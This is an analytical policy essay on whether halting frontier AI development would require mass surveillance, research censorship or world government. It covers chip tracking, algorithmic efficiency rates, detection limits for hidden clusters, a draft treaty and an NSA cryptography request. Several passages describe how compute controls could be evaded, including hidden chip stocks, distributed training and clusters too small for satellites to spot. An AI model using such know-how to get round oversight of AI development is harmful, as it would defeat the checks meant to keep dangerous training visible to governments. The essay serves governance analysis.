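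The conclusion depends heavily on the standpoint. About two decades earlier, Bostrom had counted all the people who might ever live and concluded that a delay of more than 10 million years could be justified if it cut the risk of existential catastrophe by one percentage point. Matthew Barnett objects to that argument too, partly because it treats people alive today as replaceable. The standpoint also affects *k*. If only people now alive count, most of the centuries under a lasting tyranny are left out, because nearly all its victims would be born later. If future people count as well, a permanent tyranny could be among the worst possible outcomes, but so could extinction.

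## Whether dangerous AI training will stay visible to governments

The case for an early halt assumes that dangerous training needs data centres too large to hide. Critics and advocates often agree that this is true today and that such training may one day fit in a back room. They disagree about how long the change will take and whether governments can slow it.

### Where the chips are now

Very few companies can make the hardware used to train advanced AI. TSMC produces almost all the advanced processors and dominates the packaging step that joins them to their memory. Three firms, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make that memory, and ASML is the only supplier of the most advanced lithography machines. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) conclude in *How to Catch a GPU* that governments could track every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored data centre, or halt production if tracking failed.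 They doubt that anyone could build a secret factory for frontier chips in the next few years.

Ownership of AI computing power is concentrated too. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 per cent of the world's total at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to *Hyperscalers control most compute* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware and progress. By January 2026 the world had computing power equivalent to more than 15 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, as reported in The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Five leading developers were using the equivalent of about 6 million, based on the sum of the central estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). OpenAI's share alone drew 1.9 gigawatts, enough for roughly 1.5 million American homes, and nobody could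 hide a project of that size.

The position is less secure than the percentages make it look, however. A run on 100,000 chips would use only half a per cent of the 20.2 million AI chips that Koopmanschap and Barten count worldwide. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of these to the companies that own them and attributes another 1.1 million to China, which leaves about 3.4 million with smaller or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could reduce the unexplained remainder to about a million. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal which building it is in. The sites that Epoch AI has located from public sources hold 15 per cent of the chips, although it looked only for the largest sites.

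### What governments could and couldn't undo

In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett lists fifteen ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. He sorts them into four groups and judges how easily governments could reverse each one.

| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new production | Operators finding ways to deceive chip monitoring |
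| Training thresholds | Better algorithms; new kinds of AI, or models that gain ability by running longer | Training spread across many sites; failure of research restrictions | |
| Dangerous models | Training one; releasing one; releasing one that can operate and copy itself without people | | |
| Politics | | Society's dependence on AI; geopolitical change | Company lobbying; states refusing inspection; weak enforcement |

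Everything he rates as almost impossible to reverse is either knowledge or a copy of a model. Researchers can't unlearn a better training method, and nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded. Political will, by contrast, can return after a scare. Chips fall in between, since officials can find and collect some of them at a cost.

The failures also make one another worse. A few hundred unregistered chips hardly matter while a dangerous model takes 100,000 to train, but they matter a great deal once it takes 100. Distributed training, in which a developer splits one run among several sites, could make each site small enough to escape the rules. Barnett suggests that governments could respond by capping the memory of unmonitored clusters, monitoring smaller clusters, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious patterns of data transfer. The last option would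 subject the traffic of many unrelated customers to examination, and is one of the clearer ways a rule about data centres could lead to the surveillance that critics fear.

Running a finished model is harder to control than training one, because it takes so few chips. If one copy needs eight, a million unaccounted-for chips could run 125,000 copies. To prevent this, officials would have to gather even small clusters into monitored sites, and either recognise forbidden work as it ran or check that the chips ran only approved models. They couldn't rely on deleting the dangerous model, because ordinary training leaves many copies on different chips and the developer might secretly keep one. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* warns that regulation after deployment would need "much more invasive measures", and might not work at all.

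A model that could do AI research could also improve training methods just by running, so a limit on large training runs would no longer hold those methods back. Officials who watched human researchers would miss much of the work. Developers can also make some models more capable by letting them work longer on each problem, which a limit on training doesn't cover. But if dangerous results required running models on a very large scale, developers would still need a large, visible cluster.

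Barnett admits nobody can identify the point of no return in advance, and advises governments to act early. A critic could fairly answer that this advice would apply at any date. But most of what he asks for now is modest, such as tracking chips, controlling exports of chipmaking equipment and making developers report what their models can do. He would also limit small buyers' direct purchases of AI chips and have them rent computing from cloud companies instead. That would keep the hardware easy to find, but also strengthen large companies whose market power already worries smaller rivals.

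### How fast a training run could shrink

Suppose a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips to train today. A draft treaty by Aaron Scher and colleagues, one of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, would set its monitoring limit at 16 H100 chips. The training run would have to shrink by a factor of 6,250 to fit on that many. Peter Barnett cites a range of threefold to sixtyfold for how much a run shrinks each year as methods improve. The run would fit after about eight years at the low end of that range and a little over two years at the high end.

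The example assumes that chips don't improve, research continues unhindered and the run lasts as long as before. Better chips would shorten both periods, and a halt that slowed research would lengthen them. Both would also be longer if the dangerous model needed a million chips today, by two years at the threefold rate but only about seven months at the sixtyfold rate.

The low and high rates measure different things. The threefold figure covers language models from 2012 to 2023 and only the text-prediction stage of their training. The sixtyfold figure comes from Scher's post *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which covers models from 2023 to 2025. For each of a range of scores on a set of standard tests, Scher found successive models that reached the score with less training compute, and calculated how fast the compute required was falling. The estimates ranged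 from about 2 to about 30,000 times a year, with a weighted average of roughly 60 and a median of 16. After considering other evidence, Scher settled on 20, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 200.

A commenter replied that such a wide spread showed the method was unreliable, and that developers may tune newer models to the tests. The commenter agreed that threefold was too low for what Scher was measuring, which is how quickly developers catch up with a capability that someone else has already reached. They can do this partly through distillation, which means training a small model on the output of a larger one. If governments stop development before anyone has built a dangerous model, there will be no such model to learn from, so the sixtyfold rate probably overstates how quickly a secret project could build one. That rate is a better guide to what would happen after a company had built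 a dangerous model and others had gained access to it.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50, and calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". At tenfold, the run in the example would fit on 16 chips in a little under four years. Much of the gain may come from better training data rather than better algorithms. That would make little difference to how many chips a run needs, but it would change which research a halt had to slow.

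A ban on training above 10^25 FLOP would have blocked GPT-4 in 2023 but allowed a much better model, Kimi K2.5, three years later. Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese company Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, a little over a quarter of the compute used for GPT-4. Kimi K2.5 still scores far higher than GPT-4 on Epoch AI's index of capabilities. It comes close to GPT-5, which may have taken eleven times as much compute as Kimi K2.5.

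Probably the strongest objection to compute thresholds is that better training methods reduce the compute a dangerous model needs. Advocates of thresholds allow for this to very different degrees. The limits that Koopmanschap and Barten found in four proposals range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. If a dangerous model needs 10^27 FLOP today, a ban at that level fails with the first improvement in methods. A ban at 10^24 holds until methods have improved a thousandfold, which takes about six years if they improve threefold a year and three years if they improve tenfold a year. However, the lower ban would also forbid companies from training models much weaker than those already on sale.

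A threshold also has to count later stages of training. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai, another Chinese developer, said that it built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as the previous version and that every gain came from further training. A rule that counted only the base model's training would have missed all the training that produced those gains. Scher's draft treaty sets a separate limit on later training, at a tenth of the main limit.

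### Methods that pay off only at scale

There is some evidence that the decline would be slower under a halt. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) investigated where past gains came from. An earlier study had estimated that methods became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues took a small modern model, swapped its newer components for older ones, and measured how much more compute it needed. Most components made less than a twofold difference. Even after including published estimates for improvements they hadn't tested, they found a total gain of less than a hundredfold at small scale.

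Most of the remaining gain seems to come from a few methods whose advantage grows with the size of the training run. The most important was the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, which replaced the older LSTM. In the experiments, the Transformer was about 8 times as efficient as the LSTM at a modest level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a higher one. The researchers extrapolated to 2023 training budgets and attributed a 352-fold gain to the switch from LSTMs to early Transformers alone.

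If they are right, a cap on training compute would itself slow the discovery of better methods, because researchers often can't tell whether a method works well at scale without trying it there. It would also mean that much of what looked like steady invention was companies spending more on a few old ideas, and a halt would stop that spending from growing.

The finding is less reassuring about a secret project that uses known methods. The small runs used around 10^16 FLOP, which a single H100 can perform in less than a minute. Sixteen H100s, each performing about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, would perform more than 5 × 10^22 in 100 days. That exceeds the 2023 budget at which Gundlach and colleagues expect the large gains, so a secret project of this size would still get most of the benefit of the Transformer.

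The experiments also used at most about 10^18 FLOP, so the conclusions about larger runs depend on a very long extrapolation. They didn't include reinforcement learning or test better data. Epoch AI finds the result suggestive but notes that models had recently improved without much growth in training compute, which better data would explain more easily. The study makes the slower rates more plausible under a halt, but gives no reason to expect the decline to stop.

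### The size at which detection fails

Koopmanschap and Barten ask which kinds of enforcement would still work as training runs shrink. They define a policy's "enforcement breaking point" as the compute threshold at which the policy stops working. An enforcer has to make sure that monitored chips obey the rules, that new chips go only to monitored sites, and that no large group of existing chips stays hidden. A lower threshold makes it more expensive to watch known chips and track new ones, because more people become able to break the agreement. But neither task has a breaking point, because inspectors who know where a chip is can always watch it or switch it off.

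The search for hidden chips fails because it depends on whether a building looks different from its neighbours. The table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's description of such buildings with the example of a run that takes 100,000 chips today, and treats each chip as an H100. The last row extends their reasoning to the limit in Scher's draft treaty.

| Chips on the site | Power | What an observer outside might see | Years until the run fits, at 3× / 10× / 60× a year |
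|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large chillers on an unusually small building | 2.1 / 1.0 / 0.6 |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | 4.2 / 2.0 / 1.1 |
| 100 | 100 kilowatts | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 6.3 / 3.0 / 1.7 |
| 16 | 16 kilowatts | Nothing distinctive | 8.0 / 3.8 / 2.1 |

One program that searches satellite images found every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size. Electricity records help for a while, because data centres draw power steadily day and night. But a load of 100 kilowatts doesn't stand out among millions of medium-sized commercial customers, and 16 kilowatts is roughly what two home chargers for electric cars use.

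Some capable models may already be trainable on clusters too small for satellites to spot. At the same rate of 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second per chip, about 1,700 H100s could have trained Kimi K2.5 in 100 days. This excludes the experiments before the final run, which may take more computing than the run itself. Still, governments that relied on satellites alone couldn't be sure of detecting the training of a model about as good as GPT-5.

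Deliberate concealment makes the search harder. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden facilities with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they think the largest would be difficult to conceal. But their figure of 10,000 for the smallest reliably detectable site comes from a single open study, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller ones. They also leave out legal obstacles and how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. Nor do they analyze consumer graphics chips, so their work can't show when a halt would have to cover ordinary computers.

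Even on the slowest estimate, satellites might stop being enough after about two years of unhindered research. Officials would then turn to whistleblowers, sales records, building permits and electricity bills. This would involve many more businesses than inspecting a few data centres, but it wouldn't require watching people at home, so it wouldn't by itself produce a police state. If governments also controlled all new chips from the beginning, the hidden stock couldn't grow, and they would only have to find it once. The case for a police state becomes much stronger if new chips keep slipping out of government control, or if gaming computers become powerful enough to do the training.

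### Models that anyone can download

Some developers publish the weights of their models, which lets anyone run these "open-weight" models privately. The developer can't withdraw a model after publishing its weights, and users can remove its safeguards. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), therefore calls the risk of misuse irreversible when such a model is dangerous.

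Open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. The gap averaged four months on Epoch AI's general index from January to May 2026, when the group last updated the comparison. AISI measured a gap in hacking ability of four to seven months in the summer of 2026, down from six to ten through most of 2025. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the hacking gap at six to seven months. CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, judged Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, to be about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released the previous December.

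These figures may understate how far open models lag. *How far behind are open models?* finds a gap of eight to ten months on private tests, whose questions are not available to developers, but only four to six on public ones. The gap also varies by skill. In July 2026, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had beaten the best American models in a test of front-end coding (building the visible parts of websites and apps). That month, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed K3 significantly below the latest frontier models at hacking.

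A model some months behind the leading ones can still do damage. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the update.

The gap suggests roughly how long governments would have between the first dangerous model and one that anybody could download. On these figures, it would be four to ten months, unless developers chose not to publish their models or a law stopped them. In August 2025, Epoch AI also found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched frontier models within a year or less. Once a dangerous model had spread to consumer hardware, a halt would have to cover people's own computers, even if training still required large data centres.

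## Whether a halt must police research and speech

As researchers find better methods, training a model of a given ability takes less computing power, so a government that controls only chips has to watch ever smaller clusters. The alternative is to restrict the research itself. Matthew Barnett saw the threat to free speech in such restrictions, and they are the basis of the critics' best case against a halt.

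### Why chip controls may not be enough

The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would put every cluster of more than 16 H100 chips under inspection and forbid some research. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) call such research restrictions "controversial and normally a bad idea" but include them for three reasons. First, steadily improving methods would in time make even consumer computers dangerous. Second, inspectors might get little warning of a sudden advance like the Transformer, which by one estimate they cite cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, about two years of ordinary progress. Third, some approach other than deep learning, the technique behind today's frontier models, might need so little computing that a limit on chips would miss it.

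Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor consumer computers, and think it would be wrong to try. They therefore see a research ban as a way for governments to restrict what some thousands of specialists may work on instead of inspecting everyone's computer. A critic can answer that governments could avoid both the ban and the monitoring by ending the halt sooner.

How soon a halt would need to restrict research depends on how far below the dangerous level governments set the threshold. With a modest margin, a halt of a few months could probably work without research restrictions. A halt of several years would probably need them, unless research dwindles on its own, as AI Impacts expects.

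### How much equipment and how many people

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), by Aaron Scher of MIRI, examines whether governments could enforce such a ban. That depends partly on how much computing power researchers need to test an idea. Scher cites Peter Barnett's study of the innovations behind two major models, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3. Barnett found that developers had produced about half of these innovations with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide.

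The draft treaty leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored, and researchers could have developed about half of those innovations on just eight. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so eight would have cost roughly $250,000. Few households could afford that, but many university departments could. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of this size.

However, tests on a small cluster often can't show that an idea matters, since some of the most valuable methods help mainly at scale. A secret researcher would have to guess which ideas were worth pursuing or test them on a larger cluster, where inspectors could read the training code and look for methods that nobody had published before the ban. This check would catch someone who borrowed a monitored data centre, but not a state that had hidden one of its own.

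The ban would also be easier to enforce if few people had the skills to break it. Estimates range from thousands, counting only the technical staff of frontier companies, to tens of millions, counting every software engineer and everyone who works for an AI chip company. Scher considers tens of thousands reasonable. But Scher deliberately leaves open which research the law would forbid, and the number of people under suspicion depends heavily on that. A ban on new ways to train very large general-purpose models would affect a small profession, while a ban on anything that makes machine learning cheaper would affect much of computer science.

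Scher informally estimates that a ban would reduce the effort going into frontier research to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, because most people and companies obey the law, investors would withdraw, and offenders might go to prison. If progress slowed in proportion, an improvement that now takes a year would take between 10 and 100 years. Progress would probably slow by less than that, because the remaining researchers would choose the most promising ideas and some would have government support. Scher calls the estimate speculative and says it depends on whether people believe the threat of enforcement. Even so, it suggests that a ban could achieve most of its effect by ending an open, well-funded industry, even if the police didn't catch every student who broke it.

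AI systems that can do research themselves would undermine this reasoning, because a secret project would then need chips but no experts. Scher notes that intensive monitoring of AI systems raises fewer moral and legal objections than monitoring people. The measures that intrude most on human researchers may therefore become much less useful within a few years, but a government that had introduced them might keep them anyway.

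### Twenty-eight ways to check

Scher lists 28 measures that could help governments verify a research ban. They are candidates for further study, and Scher warns that some may turn out to be undesirable. The table rearranges them by whom they reach, how intrusive they are and who could check them. The entries in the last three columns are rough judgements, not Scher's.

| Measures | Whom they reach | How deeply they intrude | Who could check them |
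|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower rewards; public commitments by leaders; briefings for researchers; signed statements of compliance (4) | People who work on AI | Very little | Ordinary courts |
| Checks on chip-design software, chip factories, company records, finished models, training code and training data (6) | Companies | Mainly on trade secrets | Inspectors from several countries |
| Resident auditors; automated code review; monitoring software on work devices; secure workplaces; advance registration of projects; review before publication (6) | Staff of AI developers, and other researchers whom officials consider high-risk | Moderately to deeply | Courts, if the law allows appeals |
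| Interviews; search warrants; spying on known targets; spying to find unknown ones; lie detectors; sting operations (6) | Suspects, researchers, officials and people close to them | Deeply | Judges for warrants; few outsiders for spying |
| Software that screens what users ask AI models; software that classifies what chips are doing; chips that run only approved models (3) | Everyone who uses AI on monitored chips | Slightly if only software reads the data, deeply if officials do | Independent technical auditors |
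| Preventing AI that can do AI research; preventing its spread; keeping existing methods and data secret (3) | Developers, and users who lose a tool | Little on privacy, more on publication | Courts |

Whistleblower rewards are among the mildest ways to enforce a halt. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher suggests offering asylum to people who inform on a secret state project, and to their families. Informants would report on a few laboratories, rather than on their neighbours as paid informants do in Bostrom's picture of a world where nuclear weapons are easy to make.

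Resident auditors also have a close precedent. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear plant since 1978. They burden the operator, but an employee who dislikes them can leave.

An AI researcher might not have that option. Scher counts people as high-risk partly because of their expertise, so someone who resigned from OpenAI to teach could remain on the list. The measures for high-risk researchers include monitoring software on their work devices and, where governments fear evasion, secure rooms without personal phones. Many employers already use such software, but here outside inspectors would oversee it. They would be watching people because of what they know rather than anything they have done, which is an illiberal use of power even if it affects only 20,000 people.

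Within each group, Scher ranks the measures roughly by how their benefits compare with their drawbacks. Lie detectors and sting operations come last among those for finding secret projects. Two American intelligence agencies, the CIA and the National Security Agency, require their staff to take polygraph tests, although scientists haven't established that the tests are reliable for screening. Scher suggests that even a weak signal could justify a closer look. But when offences are rare, such a signal would mostly lead investigators to innocent people. Suppose 20 of 20,000 researchers were breaking the ban, and a test caught 80 per cent of offenders and wrongly flagged 10 per cent of everyone else. It would flag 16 offenders and about 2,000 innocent people.

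Search warrants are more selective, because investigators need grounds for suspicion. Scher suggests that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could approve each warrant. The Chemical Weapons Convention already lets countries demand short-notice inspections that the inspected country cannot refuse, but none has ever done so. The precedent shows that states will agree to such inspections on paper, but it is little evidence of whether they would let foreigners search a laboratory.

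The measure with the widest reach, though it looks milder than any of these, is software that would screen every request to a model on monitored chips, along with the model's answers and its use of other tools, to stop people from using AI for forbidden research. AI companies already screen for some kinds of misuse. Scher thinks it would be easy to add another forbidden subject but very hard to prove to inspectors that the screening covers everything. Of the measures listed, this one comes closest to Thiel's state that monitors every keystroke, though it would cover only what people type to an AI model. The software could report only likely violations, but a government that controlled it could add political subjects to the forbidden ones.

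Governments could avoid reading users' requests by allowing chips to run only models that can't do AI research. One possible rule would limit code to 5 per cent of a model's training data and require the model to score poorly on tests of AI research. Users would keep their privacy but lose much of AI's help with programming. Developers also don't yet know how to find the upper limit of a model's abilities, so officials might approve a dangerous model by mistake.

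Scher doesn't say how long these powers should last. The draft treaty would last until the conditions around AI development were no longer catastrophically dangerous, which could take decades. Scher acknowledges that governments could misuse some measures for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. He favours using whistleblowers and intelligence work to find secret projects, and automated checks to monitor known developers. A legislature could adopt the measures in the first two rows of the table, add resident auditors, and reject most of the rest. It would then have good evidence about companies but weak evidence about hidden government projects, which lie-detector tests for its own academics would do little to find.

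### What American law would allow

In the United States, a research ban would have to satisfy the First Amendment's protection of speech. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which are orders or licensing rules that stop people from publishing instead of punishing them afterwards. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) suggests that if the government classified AI research as secret, courts might treat that as a classic prior restraint. The paper treats limits on training models and releasing their weights as less clear cases.

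The leading dispute over computer code began in the early 1990s, when Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption method called Snuffle. The State Department told him that he needed a licence because export law classed encryption as a weapon. Bernstein sued, and in 1999 two of three appeals judges sided with him in *Bernstein v. United States*. They held that cryptographers use source code, the form of a program that people write and read, to communicate ideas. They also held that the licensing rules were an unlawful prior restraint because they gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline for a decision and offered no proper review in court.

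The case is narrower and has less force than the common summary "code is speech" suggests. The appeals court withdrew the decision so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the government loosened its rules in 2000 and the rehearing never took place. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* also stresses that the court protected Snuffle because of how cryptographers used it, not simply because it was software. The judges left open whether object code, the version of a program that a machine runs, is protected, since Bernstein's case didn't involve it. The paper misreads them as denying it protection, but the distinction between source code and object code is still useful for AI.

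A new training algorithm in an article, or in source code that other researchers can read, closely resembles Snuffle. Model weights are billions of numbers that nobody can read as an argument, so the paper considers them less likely to qualify as speech, and it places chips outside the First Amendment altogether. A developer who published weights for others to study might still claim to be using them as speech. Running a very large training job is easier to treat as conduct, which legislatures have more freedom to regulate.

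Supporters of a ban can point to *United States v. Progressive*, a 1979 case in which a judge stopped The Progressive, a small political magazine, from printing an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland said he had relied on unclassified sources. But under the Atomic Energy Act, information about the design of nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone creates it, even a private citizen with no access to government files. Lawyers call such information "born secret".

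The judge forbade publication, reasoning that a mistake in the magazine's favour might contribute to nuclear annihilation, while a mistake in the government's favour would limit freedom of the press. People compare AI catastrophe with tyranny in the same way, and the judge gave great weight to the risk of catastrophe. But no appeals court ever ruled on his decision. About six months later a newspaper published similar information, the government dropped the case, and the magazine printed the article.

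The reasoning is hard to extend to AI. The judge relied on a statute that covered the information, so Congress would first have to pass one for AI. The government would then have to persuade a court that publishing a particular method would cause grave harm fairly directly. Many steps separate a paper on cheaper training from a superintelligence, and experts disagree about several of them. Nuclear weapons design also began as a secret military project, whereas researchers have published AI methods openly for decades. A "born secret" rule for AI would apply to an idea in a student's notebook even if textbooks already explained most of what the student needed to reach it.

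Scher cites the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent for keeping AI methods from spreading, and the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 as a precedent for review before publication. The second law is much narrower, because it lets the government keep patent applications secret, and applicants have already brought their work to a government office. The government can also restrict what people publish if they agree to it. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court enforced a former CIA officer's agreement to submit his writing for approval. A government could ask researchers in its own laboratories for similar agreements, but most AI researchers work elsewhere and have made no such agreement.

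An international agreement wouldn't remove these limits, since the Supreme Court held in *Reid v. Covert* (1957) that a treaty can't override the Constitution. American negotiators might therefore have to refuse a publication ban that other governments could impose quickly.

Banning experiments is legally safer than banning papers. Congress could ban work on more capable general-purpose models above a certain amount of computing and leave people free to write about anything. Such a law would shut down the large research programmes but do little about the half of past innovations that needed only a few chips. If Congress also wanted review before publication, the *Bernstein* decision shows that it would have to provide at least a narrow definition of what needs review, a short deadline and a quick route to a judge. Even then, officials would need to show that the danger justified silencing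 someone.

### A request to stop

At the end of 2026 the American government again tried to restrain research on cryptography, this time apparently without a licence or a court order. The New York Times reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their work on the subject and to confine any further research to a small team that coordinated closely with the agency (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). The report relied on unnamed sources, and neither the agency nor the companies confirmed it.

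VandeHei (2026) writes in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the discussions had begun in the summer. OpenAI, Anthropic and, to a lesser extent, Google had told officials that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies hadn't broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the work. VandeHei confirms that the administration asked for a pause and says it is unclear whether every company agreed.

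Faisal, citing a report in The Information, writes that OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told researchers in mid-November to stop using the company's models on problems whose solutions could break cryptography, because a breakthrough might "melt the internet". The NSA made its request at about the same time, so outsiders can't tell whether Chen acted on the company's initiative or the government's.

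On 2 December the NSA announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption now in use. The NSA and two other federal offices said the discoveries did not yet pose an immediate and widespread threat, according to WPXI's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems*. Three days later OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said they had restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and decided not to publish their methods. They were also adding safeguards to keep their models from helping to develop new attacks.

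The statement didn't announce a pause. It defended the testing on the grounds that early discovery gives defenders time to act, and that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. According to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), the companies appeared to be continuing their tests.

They took the point about adversaries from Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer and Turing Award winner. Goldwasser (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026) welcomes closer work with security agencies and thinks researchers should be careful about how they disclose weaknesses, but she distinguishes this caution from slowing discovery itself. She argues that cryptography is strong because researchers have spent decades openly attacking one another's systems, and that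 nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few companies.

Anthropic had handled another set of results in roughly the way Goldwasser recommends. It showed draft papers on a different family of encryption methods to outside cryptographers and the government before publishing them on 30 November. Even this limited secrecy led to days of rumours before publication, and the mathematician Elliot Glazer accused everyone who had kept the secret of causing needless panic, as Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*. A group of more than 20 cryptographers asked the AI companies to share more, including which systems had resisted attack and how hard the companies had tried to break them.

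Goldwasser's case for continuing is stronger for cryptography than for frontier AI. Cryptographic weaknesses exist before anyone finds them, and defenders can respond by moving to newer standards without them. In AI, a better training method can itself create the danger that a halt is supposed to prevent, and defenders would have nothing to switch to if it led to an uncontrolled superintelligence. Her argument about borders applies to both fields. A request to American companies doesn't bind a Chinese one, so advocates of a halt want research restrictions in a treaty.

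The NSA's request was mild by most of the measures that critics worry about. It concerned two or three companies and one branch of mathematics, and it required no home searches. Officials could make it within weeks, long before Congress could have passed a law. But no published order states what the companies had to stop, for how long, or how they could object. VandeHei reports that the administration has also rejected or pulled back several unreleased models. He compares the arrangement to a "secret regulatory regime", but he considers the government's handling of the encryption problem smart and proactive.

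A request can also avoid court review in a way that a licence can't. Bernstein could sue because a written rule kept him from publishing without a licence. Officials may try to persuade private companies to suppress speech, but the Supreme Court held in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024) that they may not use threats to make them do it. A company that had seen the government force Claude Fable off the market might take a polite question as a threat, but it would have trouble proving that it was one, and it might prefer staying on good terms with the agency to suing.

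The companies also had their own reasons to be careful, since a public break in encryption would have exposed their systems, which they now plan to move to the newer standards by mid-2027. Under a general halt, they would have to give up the research their business depends on. If it is unclear whether they fully accepted a pause on one subject, governments can't count on a request to stop the rest of their research. A rival state couldn't rely on one either, because officials in Beijing would have no way to confirm that a private request existed, what it covered or whether OpenAI had obeyed it.

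## Whether a halt needs a world government or war

Advocates of an international halt want a treaty that each side can verify, because a private request to OpenAI can't reassure Beijing. The most detailed draft is the one Scher and colleagues published in November 2025. Its fifteen articles set out who could inspect a data centre, who could change the rules and who could use force, so readers can check whether the clauses justify the fear of a world government.

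### Limits, inspectors and exits

The draft would not restrict training runs below 10^22 FLOP. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24, developers would have to show inspectors their code and data and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site before starting. Runs above 10^24 would be illegal, apart from exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars. This ceiling is low enough that the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about three times as much computing, and by mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above it. People could keep using those models, but nobody could train them further with more than 10^23 FLOP.

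Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, governments would have to bring every cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips into a declared facility. On optimistic assumptions about their speed, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach the lower limit and two years to reach the upper one. Owners would keep their chips. Large data centres could stay where they were, but the owner of a small cluster might have to move it into a bigger building and use it remotely, as cloud customers already do.

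Inspectors could install tamper-proof cameras, measure electricity use and network traffic, and rerun a computing job to check that the operator had described it truthfully. If they still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off. Military and intelligence sites could have lighter physical inspections and more automated checks. That concession might help generals accept the treaty, but a government would be most likely to hide a forbidden project at those sites.

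The treaty would have no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift the limits once researchers have been solving alignment problems successfully for several years, where alignment means getting AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend. Experts would also have to agree that the methods would work on a superintelligence. The United States and China would both have to consent to any loosening, so either could prolong the halt alone. A member could leave after 12 months' notice but would have to give up or disable its large clusters and chipmaking equipment. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this requirement goes beyond the exit terms they found in earlier treaties.

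### A council of two

A world government, as most people use the phrase, would make laws for everybody, collect taxes and run its own courts and police. The draft's central office, the Coalition Technical Body, would do none of these things. Each country would write the ban, including the limits on research, into its own law, and its own police and judges would enforce it. National intelligence agencies would look for secret projects, and national armed forces would carry out any military action.

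The office would still have a lot of power over one industry. It could interrupt a training run, and companies would need its approval to transfer AI chips, though it would normally give it. In an emergency, its director could immediately lower a compute threshold or extend the list of forbidden research, and the change would stand for thirty days before anyone had to confirm it.

The draft's Executive Council, which would sit above that office, is more open to criticism. Its only members at first would be the United States and China. They would appoint the director, and either could veto the office's decisions. Any treaty amendment the two agreed on would immediately take effect for every member. Other governments could only make recommendations. By comparison, 35 countries sit on the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites.

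Scher and colleagues argue that a small council can act quickly and reflects who leads in AI, and they expect other powerful states to join it. But Brazil or Kenya would be accepting rules that two foreign governments could change without their consent. Joint rule by two superpowers over a single industry is not world government, but Brazilians might not like it much better.

Caplan's account of how a tyranny could become permanent depends on independent rivals disappearing. Under this draft treaty, the two main rivals would remain, and each would use its own spies to check on the other. Scher and colleagues concede that governments could use the inspections and the tracking of researchers against their own people. But they think the risk is greater without a treaty, because one to ten people might then control the first superintelligence.

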